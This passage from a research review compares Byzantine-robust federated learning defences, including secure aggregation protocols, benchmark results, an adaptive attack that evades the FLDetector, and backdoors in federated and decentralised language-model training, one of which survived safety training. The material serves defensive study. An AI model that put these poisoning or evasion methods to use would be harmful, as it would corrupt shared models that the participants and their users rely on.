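Egger and Bitar tested a simple MNIST classifier with 40 clients, ten of them malicious, whose data differed greatly from one another. Adding mixing to Multi-Krum raised accuracy from 45.5 to 60.0 per cent against inner-product manipulation and from 52.8 to 61.1 per cent against reversed gradients. The gain was less than one percentage point against the *A Little Is Enough* attack. These figures are the highest accuracy in each run, so the final models may have been less accurate.

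The server still learns the distance between every pair of updates. With 40 clients, there are 780 such distances, and they would show a hospital consortium's server which members have similar patients. The distances could also support better defences. They determine the dot products between the updates after the average is subtracted, and the spectral filter can score the clients from those dot products alone.

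The main drawback is the amount of communication. Each client has to send on the order of dn² numbers per round, compared with dn for BREA and d without encryption. In the MNIST test, which has 7,840 parameters, that is about 12.5 million numbers, compared with 7,840 without encryption. With 1,000 clients and a million parameters, each client would have to send on the order of a trillion.

Egger and Bitar reduce this by replacing the gradient with a cruder estimate. All clients use the same few random directions, and each measures how its loss changes along them. With 64 directions, a client shares 64 numbers instead of 7,840. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, using only five directions per round. Training involved 15 clients, three of them malicious, and took 20,000 rounds. They report accuracy comparable to the best existing methods, but only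 for one attack and one task.

### Finding a median by counting

Egger and Bitar's protocol works only for rules based on distances, so it doesn't cover the coordinate-wise median. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes an approximate median through a series of yes-or-no questions. In each coordinate, every client answers whether its value is at most a threshold p. If more than half answer yes, the search continues below p, and otherwise above it.

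In the ten-client example, the eight honest values lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The two attackers always answer yes, and the search starts with the range from −2 to 2.

| p | Clients answering yes | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | 3 | 0.875 to 1 |

The search converges to 1.0, the sixth-lowest value. Each question halves the range, so nine questions are enough for a precision of 0.01.

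Each client splits its answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, into secret shares. The clients that receive the shares check that the answer b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1, and replace any other value with 0. A malicious client can therefore change each count by at most one.

Giskard has no central server. It arranges the clients in a tree of small, randomly chosen committees. Each committee adds up the shares it receives and passes the total up the tree. The top committee reveals the count and announces the next question. The committees' calculations require fewer than n/4 attackers, which is a stricter limit than the median's.

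The top committee also adds random noise to every count to provide differential privacy, which limits how much one client's data can change the probability of any result. The noise must increase with the number of counts. For a million parameters, ten questions each and 100 rounds, Touat and colleagues' formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 18,000 clients per count at a privacy parameter of 10. The counts could still be usable with a million phones, but with 1,000 clients they would be meaningless. The privacy guarantee would also be weak, since a parameter of 10 allows some probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000.

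Touat and colleagues simulated the effect of the noise on accuracy without running the encryption. They used 11,850 clients, 24 per cent of them malicious, on a collection of handwritten characters. Under inner-product manipulation and a privacy parameter of 100, Giskard reached 63 per cent accuracy. When each client instead added noise to its own update, the better of two robust rules reached 16 per cent. But like the median, Giskard does worse when clients differ. In a test on CIFAR-10 without privacy noise, its accuracy under the same attack fell from 57 per cent with similar clients to 21 per cent with moderately different ones.

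Touat and colleagues calculated the communication load for up to a million clients by counting the messages the protocol would send, not by running it live. Their figures cover one coordinate and ten questions. The table shows how much data the busiest client in a federation of a million would handle, and how long it would take to transfer at one gigabit per second.

| Malicious clients | Data sent and received | Transfer time |
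|---|---|---|
| 5% | 146 gigabytes | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours |
| 20% | 3.1 petabytes | 286 days |

The resources required rise steeply as the overall malicious share approaches a quarter, because committees must be much larger to keep their own malicious share below that level. Giskard needs up to 722 times less data per client than a single-committee design, but is still far from practical. With 10 per cent of clients malicious, one round for a model with only 1,000 parameters would take the busiest client about half a year.

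### Hidden updates and a malicious majority

Encryption also reduces the number of attackers a defence can tolerate. In Egger and Bitar's protocol and in Giskard, the clients carry out the secure computation themselves, so enough of them must be honest for it to work. Among 100 clients, a median on visible updates tolerates 49 attackers, Egger and Bitar's protocol tolerates at most 33, and Giskard tolerates 24.

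Trusted data does not remove this limit. The ByITFL protocol runs FLTrust on secret shares, but its sharing method requires more than two-thirds of the clients to be honest. FLTrust can withstand a malicious majority only if the server scores the updates itself, which requires seeing them. RoFL's proofs do not need an honest majority, because the server checks each one directly. But they limit only the size of each client's update, and a majority of clients sending updates in the same direction can still outweigh the rest.

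## How do the defences compare when tested side by side?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own defence or attack on data and settings they chose. Raj and colleagues note that these differences make the methods hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called FLPoison to test them under the same conditions, and ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. They trained small image models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with similar and with different clients, using either FedSGD or FedOpt. With their settings, FedOpt amounts to FedAvg with equal weights. These choices give 15 × 17 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,040 combinations.

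### Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks

Eight of the attacks corrupt updates directly to make the model worse on all inputs. The other seven start from poisoned data, mostly to plant backdoors, and some also enlarge the resulting updates. The table gives averages for selected defences, in per cent. Higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate are better for the defender.

| Defence | Accuracy under update poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under update poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Attack success under data poisoning, MNIST | Attack success under data poisoning, CIFAR-10 |
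|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1 per cent on MNIST and 71.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, so FLTrust lost very little under update poisoning. But FLTrust had an advantage over the other defences, because its server held clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. For a federation without such data, only the comparison among the other rows is relevant.

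The number of attackers also affects the ranking. On MNIST, 24 of the 50 clients appear to have been malicious, compared with four of 20 on CIFAR-10. With 50 clients, Krum's guarantee covers at most 23 attackers and Bulyan's at most 11. Both rules did worse than the plain mean under update poisoning on MNIST, but better than the mean on CIFAR-10, where four attackers are within both limits. Zhang and colleagues also raised the malicious share on MNIST from 10 to 48 per cent, using three of the update attacks. Accuracy fell by about 35 per cent with Krum and 20 per cent with FLAME, but only about 1 per cent with FLTrust and DnC.

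The trimmed mean's poor result may be due to its settings. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, the server should discard the 24 highest and 24 lowest values in each coordinate. The trimmed mean would then equal the median, since both would average the two middle values. Yet the median scored 13 points higher on MNIST, so the server probably discarded fewer than 24 values from each end.

Computing time varied even more than accuracy. On MNIST, the median, Krum and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. DnC took 735 times as long and FoolsGold 1,634 times. A detector called DeepSight took 1.7 million times as long, partly because it tests the model on up to 20,000 random inputs.

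### Why the ranking depends on the attack

Krum was slightly worse than the plain mean against update poisoning on MNIST, but it reduced the success of data poisoning from 77 to 29 per cent. This is probably because Krum either applies a client's update in full or ignores it. Attackers who can send any vector can get theirs selected, and the whole attack then reaches the model.

An attacker who trains on poisoned pictures has less control over the update. In these tests, such a client usually poisoned 20 of the 64 pictures in each batch, which probably moved its update away from the honest ones. If Krum rejects the update, none of the backdoor enters the model. The plain mean includes part of every backdoored update, and the trimmed mean removes only the coordinates where the update is extreme.

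Krum succeeded against backdoors, but it reduced the model's normal accuracy when clients had different data and trained with FedSGD. In that setting, accuracy on MNIST under data poisoning was 75.7 per cent with Krum and 94.7 per cent with the plain mean. Krum also discarded most of what the model could have learned from the honest clients.

Clipping was among the best defences against update poisoning on MNIST but hardly reduced the success of data poisoning, although its designers intended it to stop backdoors. Clipping shortens very long updates, but if almost half the clients are malicious, their clipped updates still make up almost half of the average.

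FLTrust was the best defence against data poisoning on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 its average attack success rate was 46.3 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for Krum. FLTrust lets a backdoored update keep much of its weight if the update points largely in the right direction. The lower share of attackers on CIFAR-10 should also have helped Krum. The dataset, model and share of attackers all changed together, so the benchmark cannot separate their effects.

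The averages also hide large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences, a simple backdoor that stamps a trigger on training pictures succeeded 74 per cent of the time, while an attack that alternates between planting a backdoor and disguising the update succeeded 5 per cent of the time.

### Different clients, weaker defences

To make clients differ, Zhang and colleagues drew each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. They set its parameter α to 0.5; a smaller α makes the mixes more uneven. The next table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST with FedSGD under update poisoning.

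| Defence | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 71.2 | 47.0 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 |
| FLAME | 94.4 | 55.0 |
| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 |
| FoolsGold | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 |

The differences between clients did little damage without an attack, lowering average accuracy only from 96.9 to 93.7 per cent. But they made malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones. Under the min-max attack, which scales its shift to the spread of honest updates, they lowered average accuracy from 87.2 to 27.6 per cent.

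Allouah and colleagues' breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how fast the clients' disagreement can grow, helps explain the steep fall. At 48 per cent malicious, B² would have to be below 0.083, so the clients would need to be almost identical in this respect. At 20 per cent, B² only has to be below 3. On CIFAR-10, with 20 per cent malicious and FedOpt, the min-max attack reduced accuracy only from 73.9 to 71.7 per cent when clients became different.

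FoolsGold performed well in the table, perhaps because in several of the attacks all attackers send identical vectors, which it penalises. It was much less reliable in other tests. With FedOpt, its accuracy fell from 73.4 to 41.5 per cent when clients differed from one another, and on CIFAR-10 it failed to run because its settings did not suit the larger model.

### Tests that flatter a defence

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that many tested them under conditions in which almost any defence would look good. About 30 per cent relied on MNIST alone, and about half gave all clients similar data. Around 40 per cent used only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. Only 24 per cent tested defences in the cross-device setting, and only two papers reported how well the model worked for individual clients.

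Khan and colleagues then measured how much such choices matter by testing the trimmed mean with 20 per cent of clients malicious. They used an attack designed for that rule, which pushes each coordinate against the direction in which honest clients are moving it. With FedAvg, accuracy fell by less than one point on MNIST and by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. Researchers who tested only on MNIST could have concluded that the trimmed mean stops the attack.

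The number of training rounds also affects the results. Earlier researchers trained a model on MNIST with 2,000 rounds of FedSGD, and the attack lowered its accuracy from 96 to 81 per cent. Khan and colleagues reached 98 per cent in 50 rounds of FedAvg, and the attack lowered this only to 96. Training in fewer rounds gives attackers fewer opportunities to push the model, so a defence can appear stronger when the improvement comes from the training method.

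Tests that give clients different data distribute it in different ways, which can affect the results. Khan and colleagues compared the Dirichlet method with another common one, which assigns clients to groups and gives each group extra examples of one label. Clients in the same group then have similar data, so every honest client has several others like it. On Fashion-MNIST, at the most uneven setting of each method, the trimmed mean reached 75 per cent accuracy under attack with grouped clients and 59 per cent with the Dirichlet method. A stronger attack, which adjusts its shift in every round, lowered the Dirichlet figure to 51 per cent. Without an attack, accuracy differed by only two points between the two methods.

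A single accuracy figure can also make an attack look less harmful than it is. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the examples from nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48 per cent, higher than the 43 per cent with balanced data, because the model still did fairly well on the common class. The average of the accuracies for the ten classes was only 27 per cent.

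### Attackers who adapt to the detector

FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates are hard to predict from their past ones, also did much better on simple data. In Khan and colleagues' tests, it caught every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging an honest client. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, it flagged no clients. Honest updates differ more from one another on FEMNIST, which makes false ones harder to distinguish.

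Khan and colleagues then designed an attack against FLDetector. Each malicious client calculates the update that the server will predict for it and adds a harmful shift equal in size to the average prediction error, so its own prediction error is no larger than a typical client's. The table shows the results, in per cent, when 20 per cent of clients are malicious.

| Dataset | Attackers missed, FedSGD | Honest clients flagged, FedSGD | Attackers missed, FedAvg | Honest clients flagged, FedAvg |
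|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 45 | 100 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 62 | 100 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33 | 35 | 67 | 17 |
| FEMNIST | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

On MNIST with FedSGD, the detector left the server worse off than having no detector. It kept all 20 attackers and removed 36 of the 80 honest clients, which raised the attackers' share of the clients from 20 to 31 per cent. The attack is demanding because the attackers must know how the server makes its predictions and how large the usual errors are. But attackers who control several clients could estimate those errors by training some of them honestly.

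Detection mistakes also affect how well the server can repair a poisoned model. FedRecover repairs the model by estimating how training would have gone without the flagged clients. On FEMNIST, the model had reached 82 per cent accuracy without an attack. When the detector missed 30 per cent of attackers and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of honest clients, FedRecover restored the model to only 67 per cent.

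### What an average over attacks leaves out

FLPoison's averages give every attack equal weight, but an attacker who knows the defence will choose the attack that works best against it. Suppose one defence keeps accuracy at 90 per cent under nine attacks but lets it fall to 10 per cent under a tenth, for an average of 82 per cent. Another defence that keeps accuracy at 75 per cent under all ten has a lower average but is much safer against such an attacker.

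González and colleagues' ByzFL library gives each defence a worst-case score. It records the highest accuracy reached during training under each attack, then takes the lowest of these figures. In one example, with ten honest clients and two attackers, the trimmed mean did well against a version of the attack from *A Little Is Enough* but badly against two other attacks. ByzFL also adjusts some attacks to the defence by trying shifts of several sizes and using the one that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest average.

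This adjustment can matter a great deal. In FLPoison, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced average accuracy on MNIST from 95.1 to 57.6 per cent, but on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2 to 70.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small shift that the attack's formula allowed. If four of the 20 clients are malicious, the formula gives a shift of 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 1.43 for 24 of 50. A real attacker could ignore the formula and try larger shifts until one worked.

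Averaging an attack's effect over several defences can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues rank random noise and reversed gradients among the most effective update attacks, although Khan and colleagues consider such attacks too weak for a serious test. These crude attacks rank highly because they defeat defences that look for outliers without using robust statistics. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend building robust statistics into detectors. However, the attacks' average effect on other defences is irrelevant to a server whose own defence stops them.

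Even a defence's worst result in a benchmark covers only the attacks that the benchmark includes. DnC and FLAME did well in FLPoison, but its fifteen attacks do not include Choudhary and colleagues' decoy attack, which gets past DnC, or PoisonedFL, which defeats FLAME. A benchmark can therefore provide good evidence against a defence as tested, but it cannot show that the defence would withstand other attacks.

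### How many attackers are realistic?

All clients took part in every round of the FLPoison tests, as in a small consortium of hospitals. One or two intruders can make up 10 or 20 per cent of the clients in such a consortium, but assuming shares that high is much harder to justify for a phone network.

Khan and colleagues tested a larger federation using posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of about 300,000 users counted as a client, and 50 took part in each round. The attack considerably damaged a model trained with the plain mean when 20 per cent of clients were malicious, but an attacker would have to compromise about 60,000 devices to reach that share. They found that the attack had no effect on the plain mean when fewer than 5 per cent of clients were malicious, although elsewhere they put the limit at 2 per cent.

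Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues had already argued for realistic numbers of attackers in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). According to Khan and colleagues, they concluded that federated learning is highly robust under practical conditions, even with simple defences that need little computation. But they found some effect on an undefended mean when only 0.01 per cent of clients were malicious, on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of customers' purchases, so the Stack Overflow result is not a general rule about large federations. The two papers are not independent, since Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also worked with Khan.

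These results support testing at low malicious shares, but the plain mean is still unsafe. With 2 per cent of clients malicious and 50 sampled at random, about 64 per cent of rounds contain at least one attacker. A single attacker can replace the model by multiplying its update by 50 if the server does not limit the update's length. The attack on the Stack Overflow model evidently did not scale its update this way. The server therefore needs to limit update length even when attackers are rare, and doing so adds little overhead.

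*BackFed* (2025), a backdoor benchmark, reports that leading defences have hidden weaknesses that appear when clients participate realistically and attackers adapt their triggers. It also identifies conditions in which older methods are still sufficient.

### Few tests on language models

The defences in Khan and colleagues' survey were tested only on image classification. Some researchers have since tested defences on language models, but there seems to be no comparison as broad as FLPoison. Lee and colleagues used BERT, and Egger and Bitar used RoBERTa-large, but both teams' tests covered only a few attacks. Souly and colleagues poisoned much larger models but trained them centrally.

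Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, tested a new detector on two newer families of language model, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2. Their clients used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. The original weights W of a layer stay fixed, and the clients train two thin matrices A and B, whose product gives the change:

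ΔW = (α/q)·B·A,

where q is the small inner dimension and α a scaling constant. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, ΔW has about 4.2 million entries, but with q = 8, A and B together have only 32,768. The server therefore has far fewer coordinates to check.

However, comparing A and B can make two clients look different even when they produce the same change, ΔW. For example, a client with A = B = 1 produces the same change as one with A = B = −1, but averaging their A and B separately gives no change. This is less of a problem in practice because clients start each round from the same matrices, but guarantees about the average of A and B do not carry over directly to ΔW.

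Li and colleagues' detector uses a neural network to learn relationships among groups of clients, and gives less weight to updates that do not fit them. On two topic-classification datasets, they report 1.21 per cent higher accuracy than existing defences. This gain is small, and they measured it themselves. The attackers in their threat model use a general method of avoiding detection, keeping their updates close to the current shared model, rather than an attack designed for this detector. Accuracy on topic classification is also weak evidence of how a poisoned model would behave when it writes freely.

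Li and colleagues state that nobody had specifically addressed Byzantine attacks on federated language models. In related work, *ProtegoFed* (2026) proposes a backdoor defence for federated instruction tuning, in which clients train a shared language model to follow instructions.

These defences compare participants' updates to compute a median or identify outliers, but some methods of training language models across untrusted machines do not produce comparable updates. In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the participant with the next layers, so the server has no updates to compare unless several participants hold copies of the same layers. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that an attacker who controls one intermediate stage can plant a backdoor without controlling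 the data or the rest of the model. The backdoor still worked in 60 per cent of cases after they gave the finished model safety training.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines attacks and defences in decentralised reinforcement learning, where participants improve a language model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good answers. It mentions a few test deployments but reports no known system in active use that paid its participants.
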